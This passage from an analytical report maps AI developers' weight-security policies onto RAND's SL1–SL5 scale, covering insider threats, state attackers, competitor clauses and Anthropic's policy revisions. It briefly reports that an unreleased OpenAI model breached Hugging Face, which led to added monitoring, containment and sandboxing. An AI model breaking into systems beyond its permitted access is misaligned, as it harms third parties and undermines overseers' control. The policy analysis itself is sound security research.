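- Control of the software on staff devices, which can run only approved programs. Anthropic expects this to block less sophisticated malware.
- Stricter review of changes to sensitive code, including extra reviewers for some changes and cryptographic signatures that show who made them.

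Anthropic also reports that 5.2 percent of its employees work in security or closely related roles, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range its policy expected. A year earlier, it had put the share at around 8 percent and expected it to grow. The number of security staff may still have risen, because the company was expanding quickly, and the two figures may not count the same jobs.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures match RAND's SL3 benchmark more closely than the attackers ASL-3 covers match those SL3 is meant to stop. Anthropic's two-party control matches RAND's approval by more than one person, and its regular tests by outside experts match RAND's tests by an elite outside team. Its limits on outgoing data go beyond the SL3 list. RAND asks for hardware-enforced limits at SL4, though Anthropic doesn't say that hardware enforces its own. It is less clear whether Anthropic had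 a hardened interface that makes weights hard to copy. Its 2024 plans included tools that don't give direct access to weights, but the activation report doesn't confirm that staff were using them. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its layers are independent.

Some of these controls also protect against the insiders whom Anthropic exempts. Two-party control, for example, is mainly useful against people who could otherwise reach the weights alone. So Anthropic does check its researchers, but it doesn't claim that its checks would be enough to stop one of them.

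Anthropic is fairly open about the weaknesses. It writes that its first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect" and that it still has to work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception exempts a person or system from a rule, and a thief needs only one. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many there were or whether any involved the weights. It says outside auditors reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements, but it doesn't publish their findings. The report therefore shows what kinds of measures Anthropic took, but outsiders have to take its word for how well they worked.

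### ASL-3 under version 3 of the policy

ASL-3 still applies, but Anthropic now defines it differently. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" for models that could significantly help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons. It promises protections at least as strong for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new types of such weapons.

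The policy no longer lists the attackers ASL-3 is meant to protect against, though version 2.2 and the activation report describe them. The policy now describes the security part of ASL-3 only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and links to Anthropic's 2025 announcement. Anthropic may change the specifics as long as the measures stay at least as robust, and it will publish updates in its Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. In RAND's terms, Anthropic has gone from defining ASL-3 security by a goal to defining it by a set of measures.

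In an appendix, Anthropic explains that it still uses the ASL labels for existing models' protections, but not to define what future models will need. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for that. Instead, it prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should address.

The new policy has a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, which differ from Anthropic's own tier. For models that help people who have basic training make weapons, Anthropic recommends "precautions against opportunistic theft", which sounds more like SL2 than SL3. Its own ASL-3 protections are stronger than that. For the two most dangerous kinds of model, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but doesn't commit to reaching that level on its own.

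Both ASL-3 and SL3 address insiders. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new policy as continuing ASL-3 for Anthropic's models "across the board" and as requiring protection against insiders. Both readings slightly overstate the policy. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report still has separate sections on the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 models. The strongest passage on insiders in version 3.4 of the policy, which extends to a company's chief executive, is a recommendation for the industry once AI can automate or dramatically speed up research.

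Anthropic's plan for that stage is to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. This would apply to the researchers whom ASL-3 exempts. However, the plan draws on a roadmap whose targets Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Version 3.4 neither repeats the exemption as a current rule nor withdraws it, so when matching the two scales, it is still safest to list ASL-3 as SL3 against most outsiders, with no promise about employees who can access the weights.

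## Which tiers cannot be matched, and why?

Anthropic's ASL-3 can be matched to a RAND level, with several qualifications, because Anthropic listed the attackers it had in mind. Seven of the twelve companies that METR compares give much less information. OpenAI, Amazon and Cohere list controls without specifying whom the controls should stop. Meta attaches a condition to its top tier that could imply several different RAND levels. G42 names attackers, but its tier numbers don't correspond to RAND's. NVIDIA wrote one sentence about protecting model weights, and Naver wrote none.

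The wording below for Meta, G42, Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA is what METR quoted in December 2025, so the matches apply only to that wording. Meta has since updated its framework, and OpenAI also has newer documents from 2026.

### Controls without an attacker

In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach a High threshold in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in AI self-improvement. In all three cases OpenAI requires the same security controls, which it describes in six groups:

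- Threat modelling: mapping the ways someone could reach or misuse a model, and updating the map regularly.
- Defence in depth: overlapping barriers such as data centre security, separated networks and encryption.
- Access management: staff get only the access their job needs, log in from managed devices with more than one proof of identity, and "may" need additional approvals.
- Secure development and supply chain: code reviews, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and vetting of suppliers.
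- Operational security: monitoring around the clock, prompt patching and simulated attacks.
- Auditing and transparency: regular checks by outside auditors, with public summaries.

OpenAI describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries". An amateur, a crime syndicate and a foreign intelligence service are all external adversaries, so the phrase could fit any RAND level. OpenAI also aligns its practices with general standards such as ISO 27001, but RAND had already found such frameworks of little help.

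OpenAI includes all insiders among the threats and requires the controls while a High model is still in development. However, it does not specify what kind of outsider it expects to stop or how likely that outsider is to fail.

It's also unclear how binding the list is. OpenAI put it in an appendix of illustrative safeguards and warned readers not to treat the examples as definitive, but in the security part it says it "will require" these practices. The Future of Life Institute, in a grading sheet on the same version, describes the security controls as illustrative examples only.

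An analyst could try to infer the attacker from the harm OpenAI wants to prevent. For biology and chemistry, that harm is more frequent terror attacks by non-state actors. Security should then stop terrorists from stealing the model, and RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, which points to SL3. For cybersecurity, OpenAI worries about existing attacks on a larger scale and gives professional hackers, who could be OC2 or OC3, as an example of misusers. For self-improvement, OpenAI doesn't mention a misuser. It wants the controls as a step towards the larger security investments it will need at its Critical threshold. The three High thresholds therefore suggest different attackers, and in each case the analyst is guessing what OpenAI should want from its security, which may differ from what it promises.

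OpenAI's newer documents provide better evidence. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to show how it complies with new laws in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new framework's controls on unreleased weights include approval by several people, limits on how fast anyone can access the weights through an interface, screening of employees and contractors, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and outside tests. Each of these resembles a measure in RAND's SL3 benchmark, so SL3 is the most likely match for OpenAI's High tier. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how strict the controls are, so readers can't tell, for example, whether a thief would need a day or a year to copy the weights through the interface.

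The EU's code of practice asks signatories for security measures and for a goal that names the attackers they mean to stop. OpenAI's list of controls follows the code's headings for measures, such as insider threats and security assurance. But OpenAI's stated goal is to protect its assets from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", and it doesn't name the attackers. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of its framework for the EU, so the full version may name the attackers.

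OpenAI could fix this in its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, which was under way in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was still rating its models High and Critical in early November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. One more sentence would be enough for a match. For example, "Our High controls should defeat most attempts by organised crime groups and by our own staff, including those with access to weights" would match High to SL3.

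Amazon gives more technical detail than OpenAI but doesn't name attackers either. When one of its models reaches a critical threshold, Amazon will introduce security measures "to prevent unauthorized access" to the weights, but it doesn't specify what it would add to its current practices. Its current protections include a specific encryption standard, hardware security tokens for staff, isolated networks and servers with built-in confidential computing. These don't match a single RAND level. Confidential computing is one of RAND's main SL4 measures, but encryption and security tokens would suit SL2 equally well, and the key elements that Amazon highlights don't include approval by a second person, which RAND expects at SL3.

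Cohere names kinds of attack, including malware, phishing and insider threats. This doesn't help much in matching its controls to a RAND level, because both amateurs and intelligence services can send phishing emails. Cohere has one set of controls for all its models, though it restricts internal access to unreleased weights more tightly. The controls look like those of a well-run software company, so SL2 is a reasonable guess, but the wording would also fit SL1 or SL3.

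Amazon and Cohere could make their tiers easier to match with the same kind of sentence as OpenAI. Microsoft gives fewer technical details than Amazon, but its High tier is easier to match because Microsoft names attackers.

### Meta's condition on its top tier

Meta has three security tiers. At Moderate, the measures depend on how Meta plans to release the model, which makes sense because Meta publishes the weights of some models, and published weights don't need protection from theft. At High, Meta limits access to a core research team and adds protections against hacking and theft. At Critical, it limits access to a small number of experts and adds the same protections, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

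The condition about feasibility probably rules out SL5, and the one about commercial practicability could also rule out SL4, given how much RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity. Meta decides what is practicable. It might accept the lost productivity of SL4 if it had a comfortable lead over its competitors, but settle for SL2 if it were behind. A reader can't match the tier to one level because the level could change with Meta's business even if the policy's wording stayed the same.

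Meta doesn't attach the condition to the High tier, so a literal reading would have Meta promising more for High models than for Critical ones, which it almost certainly doesn't intend.

Meta also doesn't seem to need the commercial condition for every Critical model. If a model reaches the Critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta says it will stop development and apply the measures for that tier. Such a model has no customers, so Meta could keep its weights on an isolated network at little commercial cost. Isolation alone wouldn't achieve SL4, let alone SL5, but most of the inconvenience of high security comes from having to keep using the model.

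Limiting access to "a small number of experts" helps against insiders, although Meta doesn't give a number.

Meta could keep its condition and still make a match possible by adding a minimum: "At Critical, our security will at least stop organised crime groups and insiders, and we will go further where practicable." An analyst could then enter SL3 as the minimum and treat anything above it as uncertain.

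Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach such conditions, in phrases like "as appropriate", to significant decisions such as pausing development. They accept that this may be pragmatic while the techniques are uncertain, but the wording limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materialises. Google's "generally aligned" is a milder case because Google also gives a RAND security level.

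### G42's level numbers

Read literally, level 2 of G42's four security levels corresponds to at least RAND's SL4, although its number suggests SL2. At level 2, G42 wants it to be "highly unlikely" that any malicious person or organisation could obtain the weights, and gives state-sponsored, organised crime and terrorist groups as examples. "Highly unlikely" is also a stronger promise than RAND's, which is that a system can "likely" thwart an attack.

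G42 probably doesn't mean this literally. It calls level 2 "intermediate safeguards", an extra layer of caution for models that need controlled access, and it has two higher levels. The examples may only illustrate the sorts of people who steal models. In that case, level 2 might be closer to SL2 or SL3, which is one or two RAND levels away from the literal reading.

G42's levels 3 and 4 are worded almost alike, and both require the weights to resist concerted theft attempts supported by state programmes. Level 3 also mentions "key algorithmic secrets", so it seems to protect more than level 4, which G42 calls its "maximum safeguards". G42 presumably intends level 4 to be stronger, and it might have SL4 and SL5 in mind, but it doesn't describe any difference in the attackers' resources. "Highly unlikely" at level 2 is also a firmer claim about the chance of theft than "resist" at the higher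 levels.

G42's level 2 sentence helped it get SaferAI's highest mark for goals stated in words. The sentence answers a question that most companies leave open, but G42's levels are inconsistent with one another, which becomes clear only when an analyst tries to match them all to RAND's at once.

G42 could clarify levels 2, 3 and 4 with one sentence: "Of the attacks by state groups, level 2 covers only untargeted ones, level 3 covers standard operations, and level 4 covers top-priority operations." Level 2 would then be close to SL3 against outsiders, because it would still cover organised crime and terrorists. Levels 3 and 4 would be close to SL4 and SL5, respectively. G42 would also have to mention its own employees, who aren't among its examples of thieves.

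The tier numbers in OpenAI's 2026 framework could cause similar confusion because they are unrelated to RAND's. The framework sorts models into Tiers 1 to 3 by how dangerous their abilities are, and its Tier 2 for cyberattacks closely resembles the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The 2026 framework lists the same security controls for all three tiers.

### One sentence or none

NVIDIA's sentence about "rigorous security protocols" is consistent with every RAND level, so it can't be matched to one. NVIDIA does commit to restricting access to model weights, but only "initially", perhaps because it publishes the weights of many of its models.

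NVIDIA would need to state whom it wants to stop and for how long, for example: "Until we publish a model's weights, only essential staff can reach them, and our security should stop most organised crime groups." That commitment would be close to SL3 against outsiders, but it would not address theft by essential staff.

For Naver, an analyst should leave the RAND level blank. Entering SL1 would imply that Naver can stop only amateurs, and there's no evidence for this. METR counts no capability thresholds in Naver's policy, so the policy has no dangerous-model tier to attach a security promise to. The simplest fix would be for Naver to add a sentence like xAI's, which covers current security and doesn't depend on a threshold.

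The table below continues the crosswalk for developers whose tiers can't be matched. The levels are inferences from the wording, and the last column shows what an analyst might enter if they had to choose.

| Developer and tier | What prevents a match | RAND levels that could fit | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | No outside attacker named | SL2 to SL4 | SL3, based on the 2026 list of controls |
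| Amazon, critical thresholds | No attacker named | SL2 to SL4 | None |
| Cohere, all models | Kinds of attack named, but no attackers | SL1 to SL3 | SL2, weakly |
| Meta, High | No attacker named | SL2 to SL4 | None |
| Meta, Critical | Security only as far as Meta finds it feasible and practicable | SL2 to SL4 | None |
| G42, level 2 | Literal wording much stronger than the level's label | SL2 to SL4 | SL3 against outsiders, weakly |
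| G42, levels 3 and 4 | Nearly identical wording | SL4 or SL5 | SL4 for level 3, none for level 4 |
| NVIDIA, models with frontier capabilities | One general sentence | Any | None |
| Naver | No statement on weight security | No basis for a range | None |

### Are lists of controls more useful than a named attacker?

A company could argue that its list of controls is worth more than a claim about attackers. Outsiders can't easily test xAI's claim that it can stop a motivated non-state actor, but an auditor can check whether Amazon encrypts its weights. A list also commits the company to specific actions. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, seems to take a similar approach. It requires large developers to describe their "cybersecurity practices" for protecting unreleased weights against internal and external parties, but this provision doesn't require them to state which attackers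 the practices would stop.

This is a good argument for publishing controls, but unless the developer names an attacker, nobody can tell whether the list is long enough or the controls strong enough. Approval by a second person could mean that a colleague examines each request carefully or clicks "approve" on a hundred requests a day. Either would satisfy the list, but only careful review would do much to stop a dishonest researcher. Lists also go out of date as attackers improve, while a goal such as stopping organised crime groups still applies after a company has replaced all its controls.

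Companies may have a legal reason to list security measures rather than name the attackers they will stop. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it's legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised to stop organised crime groups and one of them stole its weights, the company could appear to have broken its promise. It would be in a safer legal position if it had promised only to encrypt its weights and had done so. But readers can't tell from such a promise how well the company protects its models.

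The EU's code calls for both a goal and measures, which is the better approach. A company can name an attacker in one sentence without removing any controls from its list.

### Would more detail help thieves?

Some details would help a thief, such as how much data can leave a network before an alarm goes off, which staff can approve access, or which systems are exempt from a rule. Anthropic withheld most information of this kind when it reported on its ASL-3 controls, and it would be unreasonable to mark a company down for doing the same.

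But the type of attacker is much less sensitive. A crime group learns very little from a company's statement that it intends to stop crime groups. Naming only criminals may also reveal to foreign governments that the company doesn't expect to stop them. This might be a small disadvantage, but an intelligence service would probably test the company's defences whatever its policy said. Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI evidently thought the risk acceptable, since all three named types of attacker.

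Secrecy also doesn't explain why Amazon and OpenAI don't name the attackers their tiers are meant to stop. Both publish information about their controls, which would help a thief more than the name of an attacker. Secrecy is a better defence for NVIDIA and Naver, which disclose almost nothing about attackers or controls, but it would justify only withholding details of their controls.

A company worried about thieves could publish which attackers it aims to stop and share the details of its controls confidentially with auditors or regulators. Companies that sign the EU's code already have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so officials there may be able to match some tiers that the public can't.

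## Who aims to stop state attackers, and why do others stop short?

Few developers have publicly said they aim to keep model weights from governments, and no current promise to do so is both specific and unconditional. The table gives each company's position. For Magic, G42, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver, it is based on wording that METR collected in December 2025.

| Developer | Version and date | Position on state attackers |
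|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-4 security would stop theft by states; Anthropic required it for its most dangerous future models |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Recommends roughly SL4 to the whole industry for two kinds of model; promises only research for itself |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, and less for all others |
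| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework version 2, 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Names no outside attacker |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | High tier covers criminals and insiders; Critical tier names no attacker |
| xAI | 2025 wording | Claims to stop non-state actors only |
| Magic | December 2025 | Theft should "eventually" be extremely difficult for state-level actors |
| G42 | December 2025 | Levels 3 and 4 should resist theft attempts that state programmes support |
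| Meta | December 2025 | Names no attacker |
| Amazon, Cohere, NVIDIA, Naver | December 2025 | No position on states |

Stein-Perlman wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was the only company among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI that said it wanted to protect against states. His comparison did not include G42 or Magic. Google's level 4 arguably counts too, because RAND's SL4 covers most standard operations by states. Still, Anthropic had the clearest promise of the large developers until February 2026, when it changed that promise to a recommendation.

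### ASL-4 security

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which set out ASL-3, also named a stronger ASL-4 Security Standard that would protect weights against theft by "state-level adversaries". Anthropic required at least this standard for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, and thought such a model might need stronger security still. It also expected to require ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

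Anthropic never explained publicly what ASL-4 would involve. It listed the attackers in scope and four criteria for ASL-3, but planned to add the details for ASL-4 in a later update. It dropped the requirement in the next version, 3.0, nine months later. Stein-Perlman had already written that without more of a plan, the promise was not much better than "trust us".

Analysts therefore had little more to go on than the phrase "state-level adversaries." Stein-Perlman likened ASL-4 to SL5, presumably because he took the phrase to include the most capable states at full effort. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives RAND's SL4 as an example of what Anthropic changed from a requirement to a recommendation, which puts the old tier one level lower.

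ASL-4 seems more likely to correspond to SL4 than to SL5, though the wording allows either reading. If ASL-4 had already meant stopping the most capable states at full effort, as SL5 does, RAND's scale would have had no level left for the even higher standard that Anthropic thought it might need.

### What version 3 kept and dropped

GovAI points out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protection when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It kept ASL-3 but gave up an obligation about future models, along with its commitment to pause if it couldn't meet such obligations. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026) lists security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only among its recommendations for the whole industry.

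This advice leaves out some attackers whom the old promise seemed to cover. Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If China and the United States both joined such a regime, for example, an American developer could presumably leave Chinese intelligence services out of its planning.

Anthropic's advice is hard to reconcile with its own aim. For models that can automate research, Anthropic wants developers to argue that stolen weights won't make any team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including teams "backed by top-tier states". It estimates that SL4 would be about enough, but a leading state would probably make stealing such a model a top priority, which calls for SL5.

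For its own models at the same threshold, Anthropic promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to reach any particular level of security as a result.

### What the research projects have produced

One project tests how staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and tightly limited remote connections, and how much productivity they would lose. The other checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. That would help Anthropic notice if an attacker had secretly altered a model, but it isn't primarily a defence against theft.

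Anthropic planned to finish an inventory of the parts, costs and timelines for the isolated environment by 15 May 2026, but postponed it to 30 September, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It wanted the staff to work instead on more ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. In the same update, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

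In the October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had broadly met both goals. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, but it didn't give a figure. It had done little on physical security. It planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun adding some of the controls to its real systems. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows weights in production use to stay off the isolated network, so Anthropic is starting with the part that RAND thought hardest to isolate. However, research staff need much more flexible access to weights than customers do, and Anthropic's doubts about feasibility are probably mostly about research access.

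Anthropic recommends SL4 for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams, and it thinks its systems could plausibly do this as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of its broad security improvements by 1 July 2027, but doesn't claim that they will achieve SL4. The models could therefore exist months before it reaches that target.

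### Google DeepMind's reasons

Google chose level 2 at its weapons thresholds on the grounds that society's defences may adapt to the new danger and that higher security slows innovation. The first reason is more convincing for hacking than for biological weapons. A software company can fix a flaw within days, and the model that found it can help. Vaccines and protective equipment take far longer, and a thief can keep the weights in the meantime.

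Google's choice also makes more sense if the person who steals the model is the one who will use it. Its CBRN threshold covers models that could help attackers with low to medium resources, and they are unlikely to get through strong security. Google evidently decided that level 2 was no longer enough, since it moved these thresholds to level 2+, but that level still doesn't aim to stop states.

At level 4, Google wants the whole field to adopt this security. In the passage that Stein-Perlman quotes, Google says its measures would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Stein-Perlman also notes that Google's planning ends at SL4.

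### Did Astra give OpenAI a Critical standard?

OpenAI had no written security standard for Critical models in 2025. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards during a Critical model's development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. But the controls OpenAI described were for its High threshold, and it left the stronger standard for later.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and OpenAI wrote that Astra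 needed stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

Some of the new safeguards protect weights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, additional monitoring, and better protection and encryption of weights. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in mid-August many research projects on Astra and on hacking were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. So OpenAI seems to have had some internal standard, but neither account identifies the attackers that standard should stop, and the Critical rating doesn't seem to have led to a public standard by mid-November 2026.

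OpenAI's announcements have mostly concerned what its models might do, or what users might do with them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment: Astra's abilities and the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by another unreleased OpenAI model. Shortly before OpenAI released Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described safeguards that look for misuse and unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview published on 18 November, is organised around alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment, blocks some routes that a thief could use, but it wouldn't stop a spy who logs in with an employee's credentials and copies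 the weights from storage.

For now, the RAND level for OpenAI's Critical tier should stay blank. It is fairly clear that intelligence services would want to steal Astra, because they look for unknown software flaws themselves and Astra can find them unaided. This is a reason to want SL4 or SL5 for Astra, but OpenAI hasn't promised either.

### Clauses about competitors

Three of the four companies that Stein-Perlman compared had a clause that let them lower their protection if competitors didn't match it:

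- OpenAI could lower its safeguards if it had "rigorously" confirmed that another developer was building or releasing a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It would have to judge that this didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm and admit publicly what it was doing. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.
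- Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on" whether others across the field adopted similar ones. The passage sets no limit on how far Google could go.
- Anthropic, in the policy before version 3, might lower its requirements if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and make a case to the US government for regulation.

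xAI had no such clause, but it also had no plans for stronger security that it might want to escape.

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions, but the minimum security it requires depends on the weaker company's. If a rival could stop only amateurs, OpenAI could meet that minimum at SL2. OpenAI would also have to know how well the rival protects its weights, which most companies don't disclose.

Anthropic reversed the logic in version 3. Instead of a high requirement that it may lower, it now has a lower one that it must raise in certain situations. Two of these could require it to delay development, and both apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

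- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its advice to the industry.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this argument themselves. It must then match or exceed their overall protection.

The reversal matters most when Anthropic can't tell how secure its competitors are, which is probably the normal case because companies disclose so little about security. Suppose Anthropic is level with two such rivals. Under version 2.2, ASL-4 security would have applied, because Anthropic would have had no evidence to justify using the exception. Under version 3.4, neither situation applies, so Anthropic has to do only what is in its own plans.

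Anthropic added some procedural checks. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks from other developers, it must compare its protections with theirs in its Risk Report. If that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the commitments don't cover.

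Critics think these checks are too weak. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin lists the loss of the company's unilateral commitments among his complaints. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with decisions that he says were costly, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses on its own, but they don't oblige it to do so for security. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

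### The case for stopping short

The simplest reason to stop short is cost. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report and favours building SL5 data centres, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale ones for the United States would need tens of billions of dollars.

Speed probably matters more to companies than money. Researchers at an AI company use the weights of unreleased models every day, and strict isolation would slow much of that work. Companies will accept some overhead when they think a danger is close. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing. But OpenAI accepted that overhead after one of its own models had broken into another company, and no developer has publicly reported a state stealing its best weights.

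Anthropic's main argument is that one careful company can't do much by itself. If Anthropic paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument also applies to theft. If two companies have equally capable models and one has only SL2 security, a foreign intelligence service can steal that company's model, so the other's SL4 security would achieve little.

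However, this argument holds only when rivals' models are about equally good. A company with a clear lead has weights that a thief can't get elsewhere, so its security matters even if everyone else's is weak. Anthropic accepts this, and having the lead is one of the situations in which it must do more. The Google passage that Stein-Perlman quotes makes no exception for a leader.

When Anthropic explained version 3, it also cited RAND's judgement that strong protection against states isn't currently possible and will need help from the national security community. RAND was describing SL5, so its judgement is a good reason not to promise SL5 but a much weaker reason to drop a promise of SL4. If ASL-4 was closer to SL4, Anthropic gave up something that RAND considered very inconvenient but achievable.

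### The case against

Companies that aim to stop only criminals and terrorists assume that these groups would have to steal the weights themselves. Stein-Perlman points out that a more sophisticated attacker could steal the weights first, then let them spread by selling them, publishing them or storing them badly. He says the companies avoid discussing this.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals have a 5 percent chance of stealing a model directly and a determined state has a 50 percent chance. If one in ten copies stolen by states later leaks to criminals, those leaks add about 5 percentage points to the criminals' chance of getting the model, nearly doubling it. A company that worries only about terrorists might therefore still need some protection against states.

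The second problem is that some security measures take years to build. Anthropic describes the principle behind its original policy as "if-then", meaning that stricter safeguards follow if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. This works for a filter that a company can build in a few months, but a company would have to start on slower measures long before any model triggers the rule. In 2024, RAND estimated that the missing SL5 measures would take about five years, and Nevo writes that the United States would still be "years away" if it needed such protection tomorrow. Anthropic thinks automated research could arrive in early 2027.

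Weak security could also undermine other safety work, because Stein-Perlman expects a race once others can steal models that speed up AI research. He thinks preventing this requires SL5. Anthropic worries that strong security would make it lose its lead, while Stein-Perlman worries that weak security would make any lead worthless. Both could be right, since tightening security might set a company back several months and a single theft might erase its whole lead. Which risk is greater depends largely on how likely a theft is, and companies publish no estimates of that.

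### Acting alone or together

Stein-Perlman doesn't think any company should adopt SL5 alone, even one that puts safety first, partly because less careful companies would overtake it. He still believes that only SL5 would give real assurance of safety, even for 2025 models.

For future models, he would ideally like companies to sprint for SL5. If that costs too much, he wants each company to:

- keep its security substantially better than its competitors'
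- be ready to demonstrate this
- state publicly that security is bad because everyone is rushing
- try to coordinate, so that companies can improve together

Anthropic has adopted something close to the public statement. In its Risk Reports, it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if its contribution is small compared with that of other companies' models. It hasn't published anything that would let outsiders compare its security with its competitors'.

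Nevo thinks companies won't solve the problem because they bear only a fraction of the harm. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model to use in a future war, for example, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. A company that invests heavily in security on its own also falls behind competitors that don't. Nevo therefore proposes a national effort lasting two to three years. The White House would coordinate it across the defence, energy and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies.

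The government would pay for better hardware and software security, help screen staff, and run quarterly test attacks on important AI systems, using methods that private testers can't. It would also study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and build small pilot facilities before a full-scale one. It would own the large facilities and run them with companies, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

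Nevo calls the aim "optionality". The country would develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. This is a good answer to the worry about losing speed, because the years of preparation wouldn't slow anyone down, and the inconvenience of working under SL5 would come only if the tools were used. It also doesn't require any company to go first.

But the option might be slow to use. Anthropic's prototype was partly meant to find out which systems would take longest to change, and the right equipment alone wouldn't let a company move its research onto isolated networks. The pilot facilities would also run only finished models. Nevo suggests moving models there in an emergency if they turn out to be critical after training, but by then the weights would have spent weeks or months on ordinary networks, where a state could already have copied them.

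A purely American programme would also leave out developers elsewhere, such as G42 in Abu Dhabi. If one of them had a comparable model, a state could steal that instead. Nevo's plan therefore reduces the problem of competitors with weak security only within the United States.

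## Does a stated level show how secure a company is?

Most of the tiers compared so far are promises about future models, so they are only indirect evidence of the security a company has today. A company can have three different RAND levels: the level it promises for a certain kind of model, the level it claims to have reached, and the level actually in place. Companies publish the promised level in their policies and sometimes the claimed level in reports on particular models. Nobody publishes the level in place, and the company may not know it, because a serious attacker may not have tested its defences yet.

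A company's actual security could be higher or lower than its stated level. Google writes that its security may often exceed what its policy recommends. Anthropic said when it activated ASL-3 that its controls still had exceptions and bypasses.

### Outside estimates from 2025

In early 2025, the large developers argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, and they argued that their safeguards kept the models safe. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman points out that this argument depends both on filters that stop extremists who use a model through the company's own service and on security that stops extremists from stealing the weights. A false claim about security would undermine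 the argument, because a thief can run the model without the filters.

The table compares what the four companies promised and claimed at the time with Stein-Perlman's view of each claim.

| Company | Promised for such models | Claimed in August 2025 | Stein-Perlman's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SL2 | Has implemented SL2 | Credible, but too weak for these models |
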